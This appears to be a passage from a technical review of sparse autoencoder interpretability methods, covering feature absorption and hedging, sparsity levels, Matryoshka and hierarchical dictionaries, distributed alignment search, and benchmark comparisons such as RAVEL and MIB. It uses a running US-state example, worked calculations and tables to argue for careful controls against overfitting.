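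### Hedging in small dictionaries

A smaller dictionary has less absorption but more hedging. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows that hedging occurs when a dictionary has no feature for a concept, and part of that concept leaks into the features of correlated ones.

The simplest case is an SAE with a single feature. Suppose p occurs alone on 20% of the inputs and together with c on 5%. The feature ought to represent p and ignore c. Let its direction be cos θ · p + sin θ · c, and assume it has no bias and the same weights for encoding and decoding. Its expected squared error is then

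0.3 − 0.2 cos²θ − 0.05 (cos θ + sin θ)²

The correct direction, θ = 0, gives an error of 0.050. The error is lowest, about 0.038, at θ ≈ 13°, where the feature contains roughly a quarter as much of c as of p. The SAE that Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso trained with these frequencies learned about the same ratio. A stronger sparsity penalty doesn't prevent this, because c never occurs alone, so adding it to the feature causes no additional firings. If two concepts tend not to occur together, the feature for one acquires a negative component of the other.

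| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | pressure for sparsity | pressure for low reconstruction error |
| Concepts affected | parent and child | any correlated concepts |
| Features available | one for each concept | none for one of the concepts |
| Larger dictionary | makes it worse | makes it better |
| Main symptom | general feature fails to fire | direction includes part of another concept |

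Hedging is mainly a problem when setting a causal variable's value. If a small dictionary has a feature for "a US state" but none for Texas, a frequently mentioned state, turning that feature on also pushes the network slightly towards Texas.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso measure hedging in a real dictionary by adding 64 features and continuing training. If the old features had mixed in concepts that now have their own features, their decoder directions should lose those components. Hedging is measured by how far the old directions shift along the new ones, beyond what would be expected for random directions. On Gemma-2-2B, hedging was especially high in dictionaries of up to 4,096 features and still above zero at 65,536. In one case they added a single feature, which came to represent style sheet links in web pages. The old feature that lost most of this component fired on "rel", an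 attribute used in such links.

An experimenter therefore can't avoid both faults by choosing the right size, because shrinking the dictionary replaces absorption with hedging.

### The effect of the sparsity level

In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) argue that L0 has a correct value and that other values produce wrong features. Researchers usually treat it as a free choice between a sparser description and a more accurate one. The paper tested SAEs on data generated from 50 known directions, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. With an L0 of 18, many features were correct and some were mixtures, while with an L0 of 5, every feature was a mixture of correlated concepts.

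With L0 set too low, at 5, the wrong features reconstructed the data better than the right ones. The trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE built from the true directions. The paper also proves that, below the true L0, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the reconstruction error. In a smaller simulation with a true L0 of 2, an SAE started at the correct solution with its L0 set to 1.8 moved away from that solution during training. Ranking SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given L0, as many papers do, would reject the correct dictionary in such cases.

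When L0 is too low, a Texas feature would also contain small positive components of concepts that often occur with Texas and small negative components of concepts that rarely do. An experimenter who uses this feature to set the state to Texas then writes the whole mixture into the network. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that such mixtures help explain the disappointing results of steering models with SAE features.

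Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, but one proposed indirect measure is the average similarity (ignoring sign) between decoder directions, which rises when features are mixed because mixed features share components. In the simulations, this average was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200, and classifiers that used only a few features also worked best near that value. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is better at detecting an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one, since for one Gemma layer it hardly changed over a wide range of L0 values. There may be no single best value, because at an L0 of 750 some features seemed cleaner and others more mixed.

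The best L0 was lower in the first-letter experiments, where Chanin and colleagues obtained the highest average F1 at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the earlier layers of Gemma-2-2B and 50 to 100 in the later ones. They used different SAEs and a single kind of concept, and the best L0 varied by letter, so their results don't directly conflict with an overall optimum near 200. They also found that SAEs with a low L0 tend to have high precision and low recall, and those with a high L0 the reverse. For the variable "is a US state", the errors at a low L0 would mostly be states read as "none", and at a high L0 they would mostly be non-states read as "state".

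### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann and colleagues changed the training loss so that absorption no longer pays. Their Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from the nested Russian dolls, contains several dictionaries inside one another. For Gemma-2-2B, the smallest consisted of the first 2,048 features, the next of the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. The SAE computes all activations once and then reconstructs the input five times, using only the features of one nested dictionary each time. The main training loss is

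Σ ‖x − x̂(m)‖²

where x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m features and the sum runs over the five sizes. Features in the smallest dictionary contribute to all five reconstructions, so training puts general concepts there.

The Texas prompt shows why absorption now increases reconstruction error. Suppose the general feature is in the smallest dictionary and the Texas feature is only in the larger ones. If the general feature does not fire, the smallest dictionary reconstructs (6, 2, 0) as zero, with a squared error of 40. If it fires at 2, the reconstruction is (6, 0, 0) and the error is 4. The larger dictionaries can reconstruct the vector exactly in both cases. Keeping the general feature active therefore reduces the error by 36 on every Texas prompt, and the Texas feature only has to add (0, 2, 0).

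Bussmann and colleagues compared the result with an ordinary SAE of the same size. Both used BatchTopK, which keeps the largest activations in a batch of tokens so that the average number per token is fixed. At an L0 of 40 they found:

| | Ordinary SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

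The reduction in absorption outweighs the slightly worse reconstruction. Training also took about 50% longer. In a test that silences the features for one class, Matryoshka SAEs did better at lowering the accuracy of that class's classifier without affecting the other classifiers. An experimenter needs this selectivity to set one variable without disturbing another.

The effect also appears in a small model trained on children's stories. A dictionary of 300 features had one for female words, including names. In a dictionary of 1,000, the corresponding feature did not fire on "Lily", which had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features also had separate features for "Lily" and "Sue", but its feature for female names had no such gaps.

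But according to Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, Matryoshka SAEs have more hedging because their smallest nested dictionary is a narrow SAE. The first level in the Gemma experiment has 2,048 features, which is in the range where they measured especially high hedging. They balance absorption against hedging by giving each level's loss its own weight. Absorption gives the general feature's encoder a negative component of the child feature, and hedging gives it a positive one, so the right weights can make the two cancel.

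In a simulation with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 on the inner level gave an almost perfect dictionary. On Gemma-2-2B, multiplying the weight by about 0.75 from each level to the next smaller one improved most scores compared with both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs and kept absorption low. One set of weights probably won't suit every concept, because the correct balance depends on how often parent and child occur.

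### Dictionaries with explicit parents

In a Matryoshka SAE, the order of the features gives some indication of which are general, but the dictionary doesn't record that Texas belongs under "a US state". Other designs build this relationship into the dictionary. In *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025), a small top-level SAE represents general concepts and activates a few other autoencoders that represent more specific versions of them. The design follows the geometry described by Park and colleagues, in which one direction represents a category's presence and a separate subspace represents its possible values.

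For State, the ideal result would be a top-level feature for "a US state" with fifty features below it, one for each state. The experimenter could use the top-level feature to check whether the variable has a value and the lower ones to identify that value. The dictionary would also include the links between parent and child, so the experimenter wouldn't need labelled prompts to find them. However, the concepts that split across blocks suggest that training might not place all fifty states under one parent.

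Researchers are still developing designs to prevent absorption in 2026. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns hierarchical structures and measures absorption with the first-letter test. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) describes another recent method that learns features and parent–child links together, producing a forest of features instead of a flat list.

### Absorption scores and predictions in 2026

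The newer absorption scores avoid the slow step of silencing features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses two, both based on the activation's component along the probe direction. Full absorption requires all the main features to be silent and one other feature to supply at least 40% of this component. Mean fractional absorption also counts words where the main features fire but supply too little. If the S feature supplied 30% of the "starts with S" component on some word and another feature supplied 70%, the word would count only towards the fractional score. These scores also work in late layers, but they don't show that the model uses the absorbing feature. The same paper extends the test from letters to families of concepts, which are closer to a variable like State.

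Data with known true features would help in checking such scores. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) provides synthetic data with 16,384 known directions, many arranged in hierarchies. It scores each SAE feature by its precision and recall for the closest true direction, so a general feature loses recall if it does not fire on one child. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) uses these data to test whether common benchmark scores track the true quality of an SAE. Absorption is not among the three scores it lists as possible to validate this way.

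Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, try to predict when absorption should occur, but they use the word for almost the opposite process. In their theory, a dictionary drops its specific features and keeps only the parent. Suppose each child has the direction p + αr, where r is what distinguishes it and α is the size of that difference, and k children are active at once. If every active feature costs λ, coding the children separately costs kλ. Coding them all by the parent costs λ plus an error of kα². The parent alone is cheaper if

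λ > α²k / (k − 1)

With two active children, the penalty has to exceed 2α². With only one, no penalty is large enough, because a child feature incurs the same penalty λ as the parent and leaves no error. State has one value at a time on prompts like the one about Dallas, so the theory predicts specific features rather than a parent feature, each carrying its own copy of "a US state". This is close to the absorption found by Chanin and colleagues, where the parent's content moves into the children.

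The evidence for the formula is mixed. It predicted the transition in all 30 synthetic settings, but this check directly compared the losses of the same two strategies, so agreement was likely. SAEs trained on the synthetic data switched close to the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. For Pythia 160M, Zhang and colleagues abandoned a preregistered measure of individual features because it depended mainly on family size. Their replacement, a measure of whole word families, followed the predicted order on held-out families (partial correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers). Adding a parent direction or a child direction to the model's activations raised the parent category's score by the same median amount, as expected if the child directions contain the parent's content.

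Their theory also suggests a drawback of Matryoshka SAEs for variables with exclusive values. If the smallest dictionary already represents the parent, a specific feature adds only the difference αr, and firing it is worthwhile only if α² exceeds λ. An ordinary SAE has no such threshold when a single state is active. So if Wyoming differs only slightly from other states in the network's activations, a Matryoshka SAE may reliably represent it as a US state but have no feature for Wyoming itself.

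## Testing assembled variables against variables found by supervision

If a swap from Texas to California works in 40% of attempts, the feature groups may be poor, or they may be about as good as the network allows. To tell which, an experimenter needs a second way of finding the variable. The main alternative starts from the causal model and uses the expected answers as training labels to search the activations for a subspace that behaves as State should. In several studies, these supervised subspaces have usually done better than sets of dictionary features.

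### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced this method as distributed alignment search (DAS). For the Dallas prompt, it would work as follows:

1. The experimenter sets up the interchange intervention from Oakland to Dallas, for which the causal model predicts Sacramento.
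2. At a chosen layer and token, the experimenter takes the part of the activation vector that lies in a k-dimensional subspace from the source and the rest from the base.
3. Gradient descent turns the subspace so that the network becomes more likely to answer Sacramento. The network's own weights stay fixed.

If the columns of U are k directions of length 1 at right angles to one another, the swap is

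x′ = x + UUᵀ(x_source − x)

This resembles the formula for swapping SAE features, except that U can point anywhere in the activation space, so it can capture any information about the state that an SAE would leave in its reconstruction error.

A two-unit network shows why the subspace has to turn. It should answer "true" only if both inputs are 1, and it computes

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

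The network answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. The base (0, 1) gives the hidden values (−0.34, 0.94), and the source (1, 1) gives (0.60, 1.28). Copying h₁ from the source produces a total of 1.54, so the network answers "false", although the causal model predicts "true" once the first input is 1. The copy fails because both units mix the two inputs. Rotating the hidden values by 20° separates the inputs, and copying the first rotated coordinate then gives a total of 1.88, so the network correctly answers "true".

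DAS requires a named variable, a causal model that gives the right answer after each swap, and many prompt pairs. Training an SAE requires only raw activations, and the same dictionary can be used for variables that nobody had thought of when it was trained. But an experimenter who assembles a variable from the dictionary still needs to know which prompts are about Texas, for example, so labels are still needed after the dictionary is trained.

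DAS also requires the experimenter to pick the layer, the token and the size k, though *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns k during training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) presents DAS in a more general form, as an invertible map to new coordinates with one block for each variable and an extra block for activity that doesn't affect behaviour. The blocks correspond to cells, but DAS doesn't provide a list of their values. To set the state to California without a source prompt, the experimenter still has to find where California lies in the block.

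A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the subspace holds the variable in its name. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence implies another when the two differ by a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". A subspace for "the first word implies the second" reached 100% interchange intervention accuracy. They then trained a second rotation inside it and found that it split almost perfectly into one part for each word. The network had stored the two words there, and the relation between them had yet to be computed. The same check on a network that compares pairs of objects stayed at chance, so that network did seem to represent the relation itself. (All these accuracies are for the training pairs.)

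A subspace for State could fail in the same way by encoding the city. Swapping Dallas for Oakland would still produce "Sacramento" every time. Swapping Dallas for Houston and asking about the city itself would expose the error, because both cities are in Texas and the answer should still be about Dallas.

### Cities, countries and continents

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) made the first broad comparison with *RAVEL*, a benchmark of five kinds of entity, including cities and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. If an experimenter copies the continent cell from a prompt about Tokyo into a run about Paris, "Paris is in the continent of" should lead to "Asia", while "People in Paris speak" should still lead to "French". The Cause score is the share of swaps in which the chosen attribute takes the source's value, and the Iso score is the share in which the other attributes keep their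 original values. The final score is the average of the two.

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 2 7B, once with entities held out of training and once with prompt templates held out:

| Units | How the cell was selected | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation vector | everything | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | classifier | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| SAE features | classifier | 48.6 | 46.8 |
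| Neurons | mask trained on swaps | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS subspace | trained on swaps, Cause only | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS subspace | trained on swaps, Cause and Iso | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE features did worse than the plain neurons, but the selection was unequal. A linear classifier with a penalty on its weights learned to predict the attribute from the SAE features, and the features with large enough weights made up the cell. If three features indicate France equally well, such a classifier can keep one and drop two. The remaining feature is enough to read the country, but changing it alone leaves most of the old value in place. A mask trained directly on swaps selected the neurons. The SAE was also small by current standards, with 16,384 features trained on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences for each kind of entity. RAVEL is therefore weak evidence about what a good dictionary could do.

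The Iso score also assumes that the network doesn't compute one attribute from another. A city's country determines its continent, so a network might well compute the continent from the country. Setting the country of Paris to Japan should then change its continent to Asia, which RAVEL would count as a failure to isolate the country. Huang and colleagues allow that some attributes may not be separable in a given model. Country stayed entangled with language, and latitude with longitude, under all five supervised methods they tried.

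Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, removed the unequal selection. They used only countries and continents, 40 cities that GPT-2 knows, and every pairing of those cities. For neurons and SAE features alike, they trained a mask with a value m between 0 and 1 for each unit:

a = (1 − m)·a(base) + m·a(source)

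Training rewards the right answers after the swap and gradually pushes each m to 0 or 1. DAS learned its directions and its mask together. The four SAEs came from OpenAI, from the researcher Joseph Bloom, and from Apollo Research, a safety organisation that had trained two of them partly to preserve the model's output. When the aim was to change the country and keep the continent, the results at layer 1 were:

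| Units | Country right | Continent right | Average | Facts kept after reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 96% | 46% | 71% | 100% |
| DAS subspace | 94% | 93% | 94% | 100% |
| OpenAI SAE | 95% | 51% | 73% | 95% |
| Bloom SAE | 49% | 36% | 43% | 56% |
| Apollo SAE, first | 84% | 24% | 54% | 67% |
| Apollo SAE, second | 86% | 33% | 59% | 1% |

The last column shows how much of GPT-2's knowledge of the cities remained when it ran on reconstructed activations without any swap. Reconstruction error may explain much of the Bloom SAE's poor result, but it can hardly explain much of the OpenAI SAE's, since 95% of the knowledge remained. Oddly, the second Apollo SAE produced the right country in 86% of swaps, although its reconstruction had supposedly erased nearly all the facts. The two measurements must differ in some way that the paper doesn't explain.

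Chaudhary and Geiger conclude that only the OpenAI SAE matched the neurons. Matching them may be easy, though, because the country mask copied 89% of the neurons. Copying all of them would get every country right, and would get the continent right whenever the two cities shared one. If slightly fewer than half of the pairs did, the scores would be close to the 96% and 46% in the table. Both the neurons and the OpenAI SAE may therefore have barely separated country from continent.

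DAS finds a separation in the same activations, so the problem in this case is probably the dictionary's units. Absorption is one possible explanation. If the feature for France has absorbed the content "in Europe", no choice of features can change the country without also changing the continent. Chaudhary and Geiger did not test for this.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), extended the comparison to newer models and to variables that are steps in a calculation. One of its two tracks tests how well a method locates a causal variable. Contestants submit a map from activations to new units, along with the units they assign to the variable, and the benchmark scores each submission using interchange interventions.

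One variable is the position of the correct answer in a multiple-choice question. The causal model first finds that position and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the base question has choices A to D with the correct answer fourth, and the source question has choices P to S with the correct answer second. Copying the position from the source into the base should make the model answer B, the base's second letter, while copying the answer letter should make it answer Q. A method that fails to separate the two variables will get at least one of these answers wrong.

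Another variable is the carry in an addition. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, copying the source's carry of 0 into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32.

For neurons, principal components and SAE features, Mueller and colleagues trained a mask on swaps, as Chaudhary and Geiger had. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope and the similar Llama Scope, both public. The table gives the interchange intervention accuracy averaged over all layers, with the best layer's accuracy in brackets. The position results are for easy grade-school science questions.

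| Units | Position, Gemma 2 2B | Position, Llama 3.1 8B | Carry, Gemma 2 2B | Carry, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Neurons | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Principal components | 64 (81) | 72 (83) | 32 (44) | 37 (56) |
| SAE features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

For the position of the answer, SAE features score about 10 points or more below neurons. Both were selected by the same procedure, so the gap comes from the dictionary, its reconstruction error, or the greater difficulty of training a mask over many thousands of units. Mueller and colleagues conclude that SAE features are no better than neurons for this purpose, and the results support that for these dictionaries.

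No method exceeded 44% on the carry in Gemma, and the supervised subspace scored lowest, even at its best layer. Perhaps Gemma doesn't compute a carry at the places searched. By comparison, the experiments on 36 + 59 showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds through separate paths for the final digit and the approximate size. If the causal model is wrong, a low score for SAE features isn't evidence about the quality of the dictionary.

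DAS isn't a strict upper limit either. On Gemma, the neuron mask reached 99% for the answer letter at its best layer and DAS only 94%. A subspace of the right size can in principle reproduce any set of neurons, so DAS should do at least as well as the mask, but training can miss a good subspace, or the chosen size k may be wrong.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition based on the benchmark. Only one team entered the track for causal variables. Its two methods improved the scores considerably by using low-dimensional and non-linear maps. Entries ran on private as well as public test data, which makes simple memorisation less likely. However, non-linear maps with enough freedom can make almost any causal model fit.

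### Where a variable loses its accuracy

A single score can't separate a bad choice of features from a bad dictionary. Comparing several swaps on the same prompts would help. In an invented example, an experimenter changes the state on 100 prompts and counts how often the right capital follows:

| What the experimenter copies from the source | Right capital | Other facts unchanged |
|---|---|---|
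| Whole activation vector | 95 | 5 |
| All features, leaving the reconstruction error | 80 | 10 |
| Features selected by a trained mask | 60 | 85 |
| Features grouped by hand | 45 | 85 |

The drop from 95 to 80 is due to information in the dictionary's reconstruction error. The drop from 80 to 60 comes from the requirement to leave other facts unchanged, and it suggests that some features combine the state with something else, or that the mask trained badly. The drop from 60 to 45 is due to the grouping. A researcher who saw only the 45 might spend weeks improving the groups, although perfect groups would gain at most about 15 points.

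### Features that look separate

The masks in these studies are used to test whether a set of features can change one attribute on its own. Researchers who pick features by inspection usually rely on a weaker sign, that each feature responds to only one concept. Mueller and others examined this sign in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (December 2025), using concepts such as the sentiment, domain and tense of a text. They controlled how strongly the concepts were correlated to check whether features still respond to only one concept when, say, negative texts are mostly in the past tense.

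Features generally corresponded to at most one concept, while each concept was spread over many features. The features therefore looked well separated when judged by when they fired. But steering a feature often changed several concepts, even though different features acted on different subspaces. For example, a past-tense feature could respond only to tense and still shift sentiment when amplified.

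For State, then, a clean list of activating examples is poor evidence that changing a Texas feature won't also change the language or the topic. Low overlap between decoder directions isn't enough either, because later layers can combine the effects of separate directions. The experimenter has to change the state and then check whether the model's answers about other things stay the same, as RAVEL does with its Iso score.

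### Whether the network needs the feature

In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues tested the simplest kind of feature, one that responds to a single word and its variants. Removing such a feature should lower the model's score for that word. They removed one feature at a time by subtracting its contribution from the activation vector. As controls, they used random features from the same SAE that fired about as strongly (within a factor of two) but weren't tied to a single word.

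The test covered 208 layers across seven combinations of model and SAE. In 178 of them, removing single-word features lowered the word's score significantly more than removing the controls did. Most of the failures were in Gemma 3 1B, where only 9 of 26 layers passed with the Gemma Scope SAEs.

Most of these effects are small, so calling the features "necessary" could mislead. For proper nouns, which include state names, the score fell by 0.07 on average. If the other scores stay the same, that lowers the odds of the word by about 7%. Only 13% of the proper-noun features changed the score by more than 0.1. The network uses a typical name feature but mostly does not depend on it. For numbers, the average fall was 0.52, which lowers the odds by about 41% under the same assumption.

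Cho and colleagues also checked whether the word recovers, meaning that its rank among the candidates, calculated at the same layer, stays within twice its earlier value. The word recovered for 96 to 98% of the features with Llama Scope SAEs, compared with 62 to 71% for most of the Gemma SAEs. Where recovery is common, silencing a value group has little effect unless the group is nearly complete, because the remaining features still carry the word.

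Cho and colleagues attribute this difference to how the SAEs were trained and describe it as a contrast on the same base model. But the Llama Scope SAEs belong to two Llama-based models and the Gemma Scope SAEs to Gemma models, so the model differs as well as the SAE. The sound comparison is between Gemma Scope and BatchTopK SAEs, which share a model. Among 627 pairs of features for the same words, the BatchTopK features had larger effects on later layers. Cho and colleagues also say that their argument should rest on these within-model comparisons.

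Removing features in early layers disturbed later layers 4 to 16 times as much as removing features in late layers, but removing late-layer features affected the output more. An early-layer Texas feature is therefore a better candidate for the variable State than a late-layer one, because State should act through a later step and a late-layer feature may affect "Austin" directly.

Earlier work by Arora and others in 2026, cited in Arora and colleagues' paper on clustering, found that circuits made of MLP neurons can be about as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. Together with the MIB results, this weakens the assumption that researchers need dictionary features rather than neurons to obtain a compact causal account. Dictionary features are still easier to describe, since Patel and colleagues' pipeline could assign far more of them than neurons to named groups. This helps a person find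 the Texas group, but it does not affect whether changing the group changes the state.

### Maps that can fit anything

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls the general strategy behind DAS "what-then-where": a researcher first proposes an algorithm and then looks for a place in the network where it fits. Such a search can succeed too easily. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter and others prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. They also tested language models with random weights on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end in "Mary". The models couldn't do the task, but non-linear maps still matched them to an algorithm for it with 100% interchange intervention accuracy.

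For example, suppose an invertible map splits each activation vector into a code for the state and a remainder. The experimenter combines the code from an Oakland prompt with the remainder from a Dallas prompt. No ordinary prompt produces that combination, so the data don't determine which activation vector the map should convert it back to. A flexible map can convert it to one that makes the network output "Sacramento". In that case, the map itself converts the state to its capital, and the network only has to output "Sacramento" for some activation vector.

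One reply is to forbid complex maps. A rotation followed by a swap can't look up capitals, but it can still handle the weekday circle or the character count, since both lie in ordinary subspaces. The result then depends on the assumption that networks store variables in subspaces, which is plausible for the cases in this field.

Even a learned rotation has some freedom to fit accidental structure. Geiger and colleagues trained DAS on networks with random weights that answered at chance. DAS did not improve accuracy in small networks, but accuracy rose when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input dimensions, because a large random network contains more accidental structure. They take the experiment as a sign that DAS can't create new behaviour from random structure, though the results from small networks support this better than those from large ones.

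Another reply is to test the map on new cases. A map that has memorised the training pairs should fail on new names. For the sentences about Mary and John, MIB's private test set contains names and objects that are absent from the public data. A third reply is to fit the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network and report the difference. A non-linear map's score of 95% on the trained network means little if it scores 90% on the untrained one. Neither test justifies an unlimited map in principle, but together they show how much of a score depends on what the network has learned.

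### Freedom in choosing groups by hand

The objection to non-linear maps can also apply to assembling State from features, even though the researcher trains no such map and a swap only adds multiples of fixed directions. The researcher still chooses which features belong to Texas, which layers and tokens to change, how strongly to change them, and what threshold to use for reading a value. If these choices depend on the results, they act like the parameters of a flexible map.

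The effect can be large. Suppose that a useless group redirects the model in 5% of attempts, and that the experimenter tries 7 combinations of groups at 4 strengths for each pair of states. If the 28 attempts were independent, at least one would succeed for

1 − 0.95²⁸ = 76%

of the pairs. Real attempts are correlated, so the true figure would be lower, but any search of this kind needs a control with the same number of tries. Thresholds pose the same problem for the cell map. With a separate threshold for each of fifty states, the experimenter can correct many reading errors on the prompts at hand without learning anything about the next prompt.

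Four controls limit this freedom:

- Fix the groups, strengths and thresholds before running the test. Lindsey and colleagues did this for the feature groups in the Dallas swap. Any unavoidable search should use separate prompts.
- Hold out values and prompts. A DAS subspace trained on forty states should also work for the other ten, because all the states share it. An assembled list can't pass that test, since nobody can write Wyoming without first finding its features on prompts about Wyoming. What the experimenter can hold out is the rule for selecting features, developed on forty states and applied unchanged to the rest, as well as other cities in the same state and other questions about it.
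- Compare with random groups that match the real ones in size, layer and strength, and give them the same search. The state swaps of Birardi and Paulo included such controls. They also cite work by Heap and others (2025) which found that scores for feature descriptions and reconstruction can look similar for trained and untrained networks, so those scores can't replace a causal control.
- Repeat the assembly with another dictionary and compare the readings and swaps, as with a second seed. The results of Cho and colleagues suggest using an SAE from another family as well, because two families can give different effects for the same word.

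A DAS subspace can help interpret the last control. If two dictionaries yield different State variables and only one variable agrees with the DAS subspace on new prompts, the other is probably missing some information about the state. If the two dictionaries agree but DAS differs, the subspace may be at fault too, because it may have captured information about the city or overfitted its training pairs.
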